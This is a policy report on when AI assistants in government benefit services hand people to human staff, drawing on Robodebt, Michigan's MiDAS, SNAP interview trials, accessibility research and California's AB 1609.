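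Approvals fell by a larger percentage than applications, which suggests that the people who stopped applying were more likely to qualify than the average applicant. Suppose an area normally produces 1,000 applications and 500 approvals, and after the closure it produces 900 applications and 420 approvals. If nothing else changed, 80 of the 100 missing applicants would have qualified, compared with half of applicants in general. Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it's harder to apply?* points out that the usual argument for making it a hassle to apply assumes the opposite, that the people deterred are less likely to qualify.

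Some of the missing approvals may belong to people who did apply but, with less help from staff, sent in weaker evidence and were refused. That would mean fewer of them belong to people who never applied, but it would be no better for the agency.

Deshpande and Li found that when an office closed, crowding at neighbouring offices mattered more than longer journeys or the loss of information. Claimants could still get help at the next office, but they had to wait longer for it. They needed that help before applying, when staff could have told an unsure claimant that her claim was worth making and what evidence to bring. Moving field staff to a phone line, as Social Security did, risks similar crowding even if no offices close.

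The study's claimants lost a local office rather than a caseworker who knew them, and disability claims are unusually hard to prepare. A website may be an adequate substitute for a simple change of address.

### When applicants could start the interview themselves

Agencies can also lose applicants without removing any caseworkers. SNAP applicants must complete an interview with a caseworker, and in Los Angeles County the interview was the main obstacle. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the outcomes of applications in 2018 and 2019.

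| Outcome | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 43.5% |
| Denied: missed interview | 33.7% |
| Denied: no proof of income | 8.3% |
| Denied: other reasons | 8.0% |
| Denied: not eligible | 6.5% |

Los Angeles County rejected about five SNAP applicants for missing an interview for every one it rejected as ineligible. Missed interviews accounted for about 60% of its denials, which seems high, since Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) cite an estimate of up to half for SNAP overall. Some of these applicants may have found a job or decided they didn't want the benefit, so the figures alone don't show how many the county should have approved.

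Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2024), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, ran an experiment with 65,000 applicants to test the effect of letting applicants start the interview themselves. Moynihan, in *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*, explains that applicants with a flexible interview still get a scheduled time but can also call and do the interview whenever it suits them.

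The flexible interview raised the approval rate by 6 percentage points. If the rate would otherwise have been about 43.5%, that is roughly one extra approval for every seven that would have happened anyway. Applicants still had to meet the usual eligibility rules, so the extra approvals went to people who qualified but would have been turned away under the ordinary process. A second trial, in Boulder, Colorado, gave consistent results.

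The improvement is valuable, but even if every extra approval came from someone who would otherwise have missed an interview, more than four-fifths of the missed-interview denials would remain. Some people lose the letter or never have half an hour of privacy during office hours.

Of all the evidence on human help, this trial is the most relevant to handoffs. Indiana and Los Angeles both offered contact by phone, but a caller in Los Angeles reached someone who could complete the required step on the same call. Each version of the process had caseworkers with the authority to do the interview. The change let applicants reach one before the deadline at a time they had chosen. An assistant could check whether a person still needs an interview and, if so, offer to connect her to an interviewer while she is free to talk.

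The arrangement works only if someone answers the phone. On a line as overloaded as the one in Massachusetts, many applicants would have heard a busy message and then lost their claim.

### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did a different kind of harm by demanding that people repay benefits on evidence that couldn't show whether they owed anything. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), quotes at length the commission's overview, which explains how the debts arose.

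Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office has earnings figures from employers, but these may give only one total for the year. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between those figures and the earnings a person had reported as a reason to investigate. Each year it chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for a compliance officer to review. The officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the gap remained unexplained, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

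Robodebt reversed the order of these steps. The system sent people the employer's figure with instructions to explain the difference online. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn while on full benefit, it calculated an overpayment and raised a debt.

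A man might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose his job, claim benefits for the second half, and truthfully report no income while claiming. If his employer listed the whole year as the period of work, averaging would give $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system would then calculate a debt based on $1,000 a fortnight of undeclared income while he was on benefits, a mistake that an officer with two of his payslips would have seen.

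Officials had good reason to expect such mistakes. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. That figure includes small differences, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

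### How the letters steered people away from staff

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to direct callers to the website. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

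The website was hard to use even for people who found it. Nobody had tested its screens with recipients. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it occasionally went down. It required proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told people on its own site to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since gone out of business.

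Two groups of people got into trouble without ever showing that they needed help. People in the first group logged on, saw the right employer and the right total for the year, and confirmed both. Nobody warned them that the system would then average that total and charge them. Like the people who thought New York's WIC chatbot had taken their application, they had no reason to ask for help.

The second group never answered the letters. Many had gone to old addresses or to online accounts people no longer checked, because their benefits had ended years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of people in the online scheme (99,404) had debts that relied on averaging.

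A phone number on the letter would have helped people who opened it. Someone at the department would have needed to look for the others, as compliance officers did when they contacted each person themselves. AI assistants have the same gap, since even a perfect handoff rule applies only to people who use the assistant. Before an agency takes money from someone who hasn't answered, a member of staff should try to reach them another way.

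### Staff who could not cancel a debt

A person with authority could have prevented the harm at a clear point between the first letter and the debt. A compliance officer had that role under the old process, but nobody had it under Robodebt because the design aimed to remove human involvement at that stage.

People still tried to find a person who could help. The New Daily (2022) reports evidence to the Royal Commission about a young woman with a $12,000 debt who took her records to an office of Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The debt was the agency's mistake, but staff told her that they couldn't help and that she should just pay, and she borrowed from a payday lender.

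Phone calls could be just as fruitless, because reaching an employee doesn't get a caller a review if the employee can only repeat what is on the screen. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) reproduces an extract in which a witness to a Senate inquiry recalled staff saying on the phone, "Your circumstances have changed" when they hadn't. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that Centrelink refused to review some debts unless people produced bank statements or payslips.

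Some staff understood the problem but could do little about it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about averaging in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The large-scale launch was still months away. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017. A person in her position sees payslips alongside the calculation, and so learns about faults that no dashboard records. An agency can use that knowledge only if frontline staff can reach someone with the power to suspend the calculation.

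A recipient could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members did have the power to cancel a debt. Few people were in a position to appeal, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation and people had to work it out themselves before they could dispute it. Tribunal members still set aside a number of debts, finding that an average alone could not prove that anyone had been overpaid.

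The department fixed those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal or changed its method, and the law required it to take account of relevant rulings. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients could not easily learn that people with the same problem were winning. Giving a reviewer authority over a single case may not help other people affected by the same rule.

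By early 2017, newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers and department heads had the authority to do so but defended the scheme instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme but received misleading explanations, and he decided not to question the legality of averaging in his April 2017 report. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

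Two court cases ended averaging. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The government's top legal adviser then concluded that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop relying on them alone. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

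The department also failed to save on staff, because so many people needed help that it had to bring in large numbers of employees on short contracts. Community Legal Centres Australia says these employees lacked the expertise for the work. Hiding the phone number had postponed the demand for staff, and the people who eventually got through needed to dispute a debt as well as ask a question.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable people, easy contact by phone and in person as well as online, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. It also recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a rule against collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection. The rule on disputed debts may be the most useful for designing a handoff. Many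 agencies can't give every phone agent the power to decide a case, but they could let every agent pause collection. The young woman who went to Centrelink would not have needed the loan if the employee she met had been able to suspend her debt and send her records to a reviewer.

The Royal Commission drew on documents and sworn testimony to explain how the failure happened. Its findings can't show how many debts a working phone line would have prevented, because no group of recipients had access to one for comparison.

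### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, not just to claim that they owed money. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked claims against employers' reports and could find fraud without any employee looking at the case. When it detected a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account, and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had gone back to work and no longer checked the account. If a claimant didn't reply, the system recorded fraud by default, and the penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

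A staff member could have prevented most of these findings by checking the file and phoning the claimant after the ten days had passed, but the process included no such step. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, it reversed 93% of them. People with access to the file and the power to overturn the result could evidently recognise the errors, but by then the agency had already seized some claimants' wages and tax refunds.

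Adding an employee to the process did not solve the problem by itself. A later review included findings in which staff had played some part, and about 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between 93% and 44% doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But a 44% error rate suggests that many employees were approving what the system produced. To catch the errors, they would have needed time to contact claimants and the authority to accept their answers.

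## What accessibility research says about who needs another channel

An employee with the time and authority to fix a case can't help someone who has no usable way to reach them. Michigan sent many of its questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking, but phoning everyone instead would have shut out some Deaf claimants. Every channel requires something, such as hearing, speech, memory, literacy or a data plan. Research with disabled and older people shows fairly precisely where chat and voice assistants require too much, although most of the studies are small and few involve government benefits.

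### Memory and finding the words

Voice menus are hard on memory. A caller has to remember one option and its number while listening to the next, then work out whether a missing payment belongs under "accounts" or "billing". According to *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), an early draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, designers often assume that people can remember about seven options. Some can manage only two or three. Putting the option before the number helps a little. With "to speak to a nurse, press 2", the caller can decide whether they want the nurse before having to remember the number.

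With assistants that accept ordinary speech, callers don't have to choose from a list, but they have to explain the problem in their own words. This can be harder for people with aphasia, who have trouble producing language, and for autistic people who find it harder to speak under stress. W3C recommends giving them a fallback, such as a simple menu, a text option or a transfer to a person.

Referring people to someone else can itself cause problems. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). The researchers interviewed 31 of them about the medical assistants, health apps and companion chatbots they used, and asked doctors or relatives about the other 14. Many of these systems told users to see a doctor or required a relative's approval before they could act.

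One man asked whether his dizziness was serious, and trusted the assistant more because it listed several possibilities and told him to contact a doctor. The same man resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another man tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app wouldn't let him until it recognised a second person's face.

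Almost everyone with mild impairment described tensions like these, while hardly any such complaints came up in the severe cases. But the researchers had to learn about all the severe cases from doctors and relatives, one of whom said of a woman that she "just does whatever she's told". Meng and colleagues warn against taking the lack of complaints as a sign that the design works. A benefits assistant that waits for a complaint or a request would miss the people least able to make one. Sending them to a relative is also a poor substitute for handing them off to the agency, since the relative can't reopen a case and may be the person who controls their money.

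For some other groups, researchers know even less. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) describes a review of 43 studies of conversational voice interfaces for people with Down syndrome. Most of the studies were short and took place in controlled settings. Such studies can't show whether someone will manage a benefit renewal alone at home.

### Voice lines that stop listening

A person who stutters may block on a word, making no sound for a moment, and a voice assistant may treat the silence as the end of the sentence. In a survey reported in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), about 42% of people who stutter said they didn't use voice-based AI tools at all. Those who did often rated mainstream assistants such as Siri as not very accessible or worse. On Social Security's phone line, callers ask for a person by saying "agent", which works poorly for someone who blocks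 on that word. W3C recommends reserving a key for reaching a person, usually 0.

People who speak through a communication device have a similar problem, because composing a sentence can take longer than the system waits. Extra time would help both groups and costs little, so an agency should lengthen the timeout before deciding that these callers need a handoff.

The system may also mishear a caller without detecting it. Voice systems often ask people to repeat themselves when the system's confidence is low. W3C's *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022) says designers should rely on this only after checking that confidence closely tracks accuracy for people with speech disabilities. The handoff threshold needs the same check, because an assistant can be well calibrated for callers on average and still be far too confident about the callers it understands worst.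 If it hears "I sent the form" as "send the form" with 97% confidence, it will post a blank form instead of handing the caller off.

In the survey, people who stutter generally preferred a transcript of what they meant to say over one that recorded every repetition, so the notes that go to a caseworker in a warm transfer should also record what the person meant to say.

### Chat windows and screen readers

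Blind people often use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a page or sends them to a braille display. They may not know a chat reply has arrived unless the page's code has the screen reader announce it. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat tool that its designers refined with a blind co-author. The tool announces that the AI is thinking, reads out each reply, labels every message with its speaker and lets people jump between messages by heading. It also keeps their place when new text appears.

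These features matter even more during a handoff, because the speaker changes. If the page doesn't announce that an employee has joined, a blind claimant may keep typing short phrases as if to software, instead of explaining their case more fully, as people in Norway often did once they reached a person. A chat that opens in a new window can also leave a screen-reader user stuck in the old one. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025) checked chatbots on live websites with automated tools and by hand, and warns that poor compliance with accessibility standards could alienate many users.

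An accessible assistant can be the better channel for a blind person. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One blind participant uploads PDFs that a screen reader can't handle and has the assistant read them word for word. Benefits notices are often PDFs too, and a claimant who can't read hers may find this more useful than a clerk who offers to post another copy.

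### Age, literacy, language and internet access

Older people who don't use an assistant may still want to learn. *Learning from Elders* (2025) describes a survey at a large retirement community in Seattle, where 85% of residents were interested in learning more about the technologies available to them, but only 0% to 12% actively used them, partly because of small type and complicated screens. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and Lyu, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found that older people mostly had low acceptance of conversational agents for health, partly because they worried about privacy and losing their independence.

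According to research summarised in *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025), older people tend to prefer learning without making errors, while using a general-purpose assistant involves trying something, failing and rephrasing. Some became so careful to avoid errors that they found the system harder to learn. Someone like this may give up after one bad answer, before a rule that hands people off after three failures would apply.

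Some people need human help before they can use an AI assistant. In *Harnessing an Artificial Intelligence–Based Large Language Model With Personal Health Record Capability*, a heart patient who wasn't used to apps needed two hospital visits to learn to use the assistant. Another almost gave up, and learned only after a nurse and then the patient's son spent a long time teaching them. A benefits office could offer the same coaching at its counter, though few claimants have someone like the nurse who can teach them for that long.

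Older chatbots required users to be able to read and write. *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* quotes a user in the Philippines who had to copy the program's exact words, including the apostrophe. In Jamaica, some participants reportedly didn't recognise that the chatbot was automated, so they would have had no reason to ask for a person.

Language models are much more forgiving, and careful design can make them easier still to use. For *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, researchers in Beijing worked with 20 patients and caregivers and 16 community health workers. Participants had trouble starting a conversation with the chatbot, correcting its errors and steering it. After the researchers redesigned the dialogue for people with low literacy, using the chatbot took two-thirds less skill with AI by the team's own measure, and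 all eight pilot users said they understood more in simulated consultations. The pilot was very small, but it suggests that low literacy alone is a weak reason to send someone to a human queue.

*Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, a US survey, found that caregivers with lower cognitive ability and less internet literacy were more likely to use chatbots for caregiving. These caregivers may find chatbots easier than other sources, or they may be less able to notice wrong answers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, some of the people who seem most comfortable with an assistant would need a handoff without knowing it.

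Redesigning the conversation doesn't help people who can't get online. In *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response*, people in Malawi said that most villagers had no smartphone and that the chatbot offered only Chichewa and English. Using WhatsApp did make the chatbot cheaper for people who had a phone, because they needed only a data bundle that many could already afford.

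Language should be the easier problem to fix, since Propel's tool switched to Haitian Creole without anyone planning it. But a handoff may send a claimant who has explained her whole case in Creole to a clerk who speaks only English. That would make things worse for her unless the agency had an interpreter ready.

### When the human channel is the barrier

Lorna's assistant gave her a phone number. If she were Deaf, she would probably have needed a relay service, in which an operator or sign language interpreter passes messages between the two sides. Customer Experience Dive reports that relay calls take about 30% to 40% longer than ordinary ones. A voice menu may also time out while the interpreter is still signing the options.

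The National Association of the Deaf quotes the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as observing that businesses sometimes refuse relay calls or hang up on them. Its 2020 guidance explains that US rules require businesses open to the public to answer relay calls like any others. Consumerist's *Citibank Demands That Hearing-Impaired Customer Call Them, Hangs Up When She Does* (2014) describes a customer who had to phone the bank to verify a transaction. She tried thirteen times in a few days, and the bank hung up each time. An employee later justified an odd security question by saying that the bank couldn't reach her by phone. The case is old, but a warm transfer to a line that hangs up on relay calls would still fail.

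Identity checks make customer service calls harder for Deaf and hard of hearing people. *Enabling Telecommunication Relay Service Research with ACE Omni Platform* (2026) summarises interviews with Deaf and hard of hearing people about proving who they were on these calls. Interviewees described having to find someone to help and share private details in front of that person. Some representatives then refused to deal with the helper.

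Video calls with staff who sign let Deaf people talk to a service without an intermediary. Stacey Baxter, writing for the US group Next Century Cities, says that after the FCC introduced these calls in 2014, calls from people who use American Sign Language (ASL) tripled and relay calls nearly disappeared. The increase suggests that many Deaf people had been going without answers, so a low number of relay calls would be a bad measure of how many need help. But Baxter gives no starting figure and is arguing for the service. CSD, which provides such calls, estimates that 2 to 3 million people in the United States use ASL. Text chat can't always replace signed calls, because ASL is a separate language from English and the main language of many people who sign.

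Talking to staff at an office counter can be difficult too. Deaf participants in *Customizing Generated Signs and Voices of AI Avatars* (2024) said hearing people often lacked the patience to clarify things, and one recalled an embarrassing attempt to buy a train ticket from a clerk. All the participants were enthusiastic about the idea of an AI interpreter, but they had not used a working one in an office.

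Other people can use a human channel but would rather not. Six of the 12 people in Taheri and colleagues' study felt freer telling an assistant about a disability than telling a person, or found it less effort. A blind participant had told rideshare drivers about not being able to see the car, and the drivers had cancelled. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) found that Reddit users discussing their mental health similarly valued validation from something that wouldn't judge them. People who post about ChatGPT aren't representative of claimants, but someone ashamed of needing food aid could easily feel the same way.

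Whether people prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents depends on who else will see the information. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer the AI if it didn't save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would still prefer it if a technology company received the images. An agency that wants to offer a private alternative to a clerk would therefore need to limit what it keeps and say so before the person starts typing.

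The right handoff is to a channel the person can use, and a channel that helps one claimant can be unusable for another.

| Person | Handoff likely to fail | Handoff more likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and doesn't use a voice phone | A phone number | Video call with staff who sign |
| Stutters | A voice line with short timeouts | Text chat, or a direct line to patient staff |
| Can't manage menus | A number that leads to another menu | Direct transfer to a trained employee |
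| Uses a screen reader | A chat in a new, unlabelled window | The same chat window, or a phone call |
| Dreads phone calls | An unexpected callback | Text chat with a person |
| Has no internet | A link to live chat | Phone, office or home visit |

The table shows which channels an agency needs to have, but not which one to offer a particular person, because people in the same row differ. Some Deaf people want an interpreter, for example, while others want text. An agency with good human channels still needs an accessible assistant. As Speech Technology's *Natural Language Interfaces That Everyone Can Use* points out, human agents may not always be available, and a blind claimant should be able to check a deposit date at midnight like anyone else.

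### What W3C's guidance asks for

The main international standard for accessible websites is W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Version 2.2 includes a rule called Consistent Help at Level A, the basic level that every conforming site must meet. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.2.6 Consistent Help (Level A)* lists the four kinds of help the rule covers: human contact details, a way of messaging a person, a self-help page, and an automated contact such as a chatbot. If a site repeats any of these on several pages, they must appear in the same order relative to the other content.

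The rule governs only where help appears. A site with no help can pass, and so can a site that has a chatbot in the same corner of every page but no way to reach a person. W3C says the rule does not require a site to offer help or to have a human available at all times. An agency could therefore meet this part of the standard and still leave everyone in the table above without another channel.

W3C's advice on designing for people with cognitive disabilities goes much further, but a site can conform without following it. The advice is that a chatbot should recognise misspelled words and give human contact details if it hasn't answered satisfactorily after three attempts. If there is no human support, the site should say so to spare people the energy of looking for it. The contact details should lead to the team responsible for the task, not a general line, because every extra layer delays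 help, as it did when Lorna lost days between a clerk and a caseworker.

Three attempts is a sensible upper limit, but it's too many when the assistant can't succeed, as with a question about a case file it can't open. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* sets the better aim of making human help available at every step, in as few steps as possible, through whichever channel the person prefers. It notes that sites often offer human help only to people who can navigate a complex system, so those who need it most never reach it.

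The 2026 draft on voice systems also says that callers who can't use the automated system should get an easy transfer instead of another number to dial, which would rule out how Lorna's assistant treated her. W3C adds that human helpers too often put people back into the system they couldn't use. An agency could check for this by counting how many people return to the assistant soon after a handoff. W3C labels the document a work in progress, and researchers have tested only some of its proposals with disabled people.

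The 2022 draft on natural language interfaces is mostly about preventing the need for a handoff. It recommends that designers avoid time limits where possible, repeat things on request, offer simpler language, and let people review the whole conversation. It also recommends that the system summarise what the person has said and ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. If the summary had explained what would happen next, this step would also have helped the Australians who confirmed a yearly income without knowing that the government would average it.

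W3C (2026) is drafting WCAG 3, which still needs several years of work. The September draft would require that websites not depend on speech alone, offer live text alongside voice calls, and never use a person's voice as the only way to identify them. These requirements would help people who can't use voice lines. But the draft is weaker than the current standard on help, because it makes consistent help a supplemental requirement that a site can skip and still conform. It also doesn't require sites to provide a human. MITRE's *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* notes that WCAG doesn't specifically address the wide range of cognitive abilities among users, and that testing with users will ultimately show how accessible a chatbot is.

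### Whether an assistant should infer a disability

A language model could try to infer from someone's writing or speech that they have a condition such as dementia, and hand them off early. The argument for this is that many people won't ask for a human. The people with severe impairment in Meng and colleagues' study rarely complained, and older people who fear errors may leave after the first one. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study observed that an assistant, unlike a person, never asks about disability, so users have to bring it up themselves, which is tiring for anyone who types slowly.

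These signs are unreliable, however. *Cripping AI* (2026) explains that people who stutter can sound fluent by replacing every word they would block on, while a speaker who pauses on purpose can appear to stutter. Writing is no more reliable. Autistic people in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) had ChatGPT turn blunt messages into professional ones, so an assistant analysing the style of those messages would be analysing ChatGPT's prose. Misspellings could come from dyslexia, a second language or a cracked phone screen.

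Even fairly good software for detecting who can't manage a chat would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who contact an agency have an impairment that makes the chat unmanageable, and the software detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people, of whom only 40, or about 30%, have such an impairment. It would also miss ten people who needed help. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the condition is uncommon.

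How much these errors matter depends on what the assistant does next. If it only offers to connect people to a human, the 95 people it wrongly flagged lose a few seconds. If it simplifies every answer, demands a relative's approval or writes "possible dementia" in the file, it treats them the way the man who asked for his dignity felt he was treated. It may also be wrong about what they need, since a diagnosis doesn't determine that. Five participants in Taheri and colleagues' study had told an assistant about a physical limit and later got advice that ignored it, such as a suggestion that a wheelchair user take a walk.

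The privacy objection is stronger for a benefits agency than for a shop, because the agency may also decide whether the person counts as disabled. A guess from a chat about a late deposit could influence that decision, and it could do harm in either direction. For example, a claimant whose messages read smoothly because software wrote them might find a note that she showed no sign of difficulty. Taheri and colleagues argue that a system that infers a disability creates a disclosure the person never made. They recommend letting people see the inference and confirm, correct or discard it.

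That is a reasonable safeguard for a personal assistant with a long memory. In a benefits chat, telling someone they seem cognitively impaired would be insulting even if it were correct. It's better to ask about needs. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 participants first described an instruction, such as avoiding stray punctuation because they used a screen reader. None of them proposed that an assistant ask about disability. One would have answered such a question, and another was uncomfortable with the idea.

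An assistant could therefore start by offering everyone the same short choice of carrying on here, texting with a person, getting a call, or using sign language video. It could repeat the offer whenever it fails to answer. In the invented example, the offer would reach all 50 people who needed it, including the ten the detector missed, and would reveal nothing about anyone. The other 950 would have an extra line to read, and the agency would have to staff each option.

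Offering choices can fail too, because someone with severe impairment may not understand them. People with milder impairment can find extra steps exhausting, and one participant in Meng and colleagues' study said the accessibility features had themselves become big barriers. For these people, the assistant can respond to what has gone wrong without guessing why. A caller the system has cut off twice needs another channel whether she stutters, has a bad signal or is on a noisy bus. If someone has asked the same question three times, the assistant could offer a person directly, with a single button to accept. Anyone likely to miss even that will need staff to make contact, or a representative they have chosen.

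The evidence for asking people about their needs comes partly from a small and unusual group. All of Taheri and colleagues' participants used assistants at least twice a week or had done so in the past, and several worked in technology, so they were probably better than most claimants at describing a need. But staff can act on a stated need, and that advantage doesn't depend on the sample. If the case notes include "text only, allow extra time", the caseworker knows not to phone, whereas with a suspected diagnosis she would have to guess what the person needs. The agency should let the person see and delete the note, because needs change. After one participant mentioned caregivers to an assistant, it ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap.

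## What laws and AI developers' rules require

An agency that offers everyone a choice of text, phone call or sign language video has to pay staff for each, so many will do it only if required to. A new California law, AB 1609, requires large companies to provide a person on request. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2026, promising "Less time running in circles with customer service chatbots" (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026).

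### Who has to obey California's law

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies only to a "large private business", meaning a company that serves customers and takes in over $500 million a year nationwide. The law does not cover public agencies and mentions government entities only once, in an exemption for phone and chat lines that businesses keep for dealing with other organisations.

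The law probably doesn't cover private contractors that run an agency's phone line either. IBM would have passed the revenue test when it ran Indiana's call centres, but the law counts a service only if the customer pays for it, and people claiming food aid pay nothing.

Several private services are also exempt, including credit reporting agencies. Telephone and water services are exempt if they comply with the state utility regulator's rules. Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything a patient would call about, including appointments and bills. The hospital exemption is awkward because the Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, had argued for the bill partly on the ground that delays can cut people off from medication and health care. Pharmacies are still covered, but they can comply by returning a call within one business hour.

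### What a customer can demand

During business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. Any commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request is enough. For example, a bank customer could type that she wants to talk to someone.

The bank would then have to make a good-faith effort either to connect her to a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she was connected, it would have to try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and her total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit would not apply if she asked by email, web form or voicemail.

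Most of these duties require only a good-faith effort. A company has made one if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance, so a company that staffs its lines sensibly has not broken the law if people still wait on a busy day. Emergencies and technical outages also excuse a company. But a good-faith effort is not enough for two of the duties. The company must provide a way to ask for a person, and it must not present a chatbot as human.

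Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't require companies to record how long people wait. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) pointed out the same gap in an early version of the bill, noting that prosecutors would have to build a case from consumer complaints alone.

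Earlier versions of AB 1609 were stricter. In March, the limits were five minutes to reach a person and ten minutes of waiting in total. The April version, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), had already moved to 15 minutes and a good-faith standard, but it also required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone. Later amendments removed both requirements. As a result, AB 1609 now lets a company respond with a phone call to someone who can't use a voice line, though disability law may still help that person.

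### The arguments for and against the California law

A union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the bill. The Assembly committee quotes its argument that chatbots leave people with complicated problems stuck in loops and threaten the jobs of the people who could help. The concern about jobs explains some of the bill's support, but it doesn't help determine when a customer needs a person.

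The evidence on what customers want is weaker than it looks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or longer, so a 15-minute limit is too long for most of them. Respondents also weren't dealing with a particular problem or chatbot when they answered.

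Industry groups opposed the bill, citing cost and flexibility. In a June letter on behalf of banks, insurers and technology companies, CalChamber (2026), the state chamber of commerce, argued that fixed time limits would rush employees into mistakes and stop companies from dealing with urgent calls first. It added that companies might have to keep enough staff all day to cover their busiest hour. In an earlier letter, CalChamber (2026) asked how the Attorney General could measure or audit a "good faith effort."

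The concern about urgent calls is fair, but the final law largely resolves it, because a company can give routine callers an appointment and take emergencies immediately. The concern about rushed staff is harder to dismiss, because an employee who can see the wait approaching 15 minutes will feel pressure to hurry, even though the law limits waiting time and not the length of a conversation.

CalChamber also wanted the duties to begin only if the chatbot could not deal with the customer's concerns. This would have changed the law fundamentally, since the company's own software would in effect have determined whether it had failed. Legislators left the condition out. The final text refers to customers "who require customer assistance", so a company might argue that a request alone is not enough, but on a natural reading it is.

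CalChamber also asked whether a company meets the 15-minute requirement by connecting the customer to any live employee, or only to one who can solve the problem. The final definition of a customer service agent includes anyone who provides direct service or support for the company. It doesn't require the agent to have access to the customer's file or the power to change anything. AB 1609 therefore gives customers access to a person, but any right to have a person review their case would have to come from another law.

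### What European law adds

The closest European equivalent covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan or insurance policy bought online. Directive 2023/2673 (Council of the EU and European Parliament, 2023) gives consumers dealing with a company's online tools the right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before signing the contract. The directive applies from June 19, 2026, according to DigitalGenius, a customer service software company.

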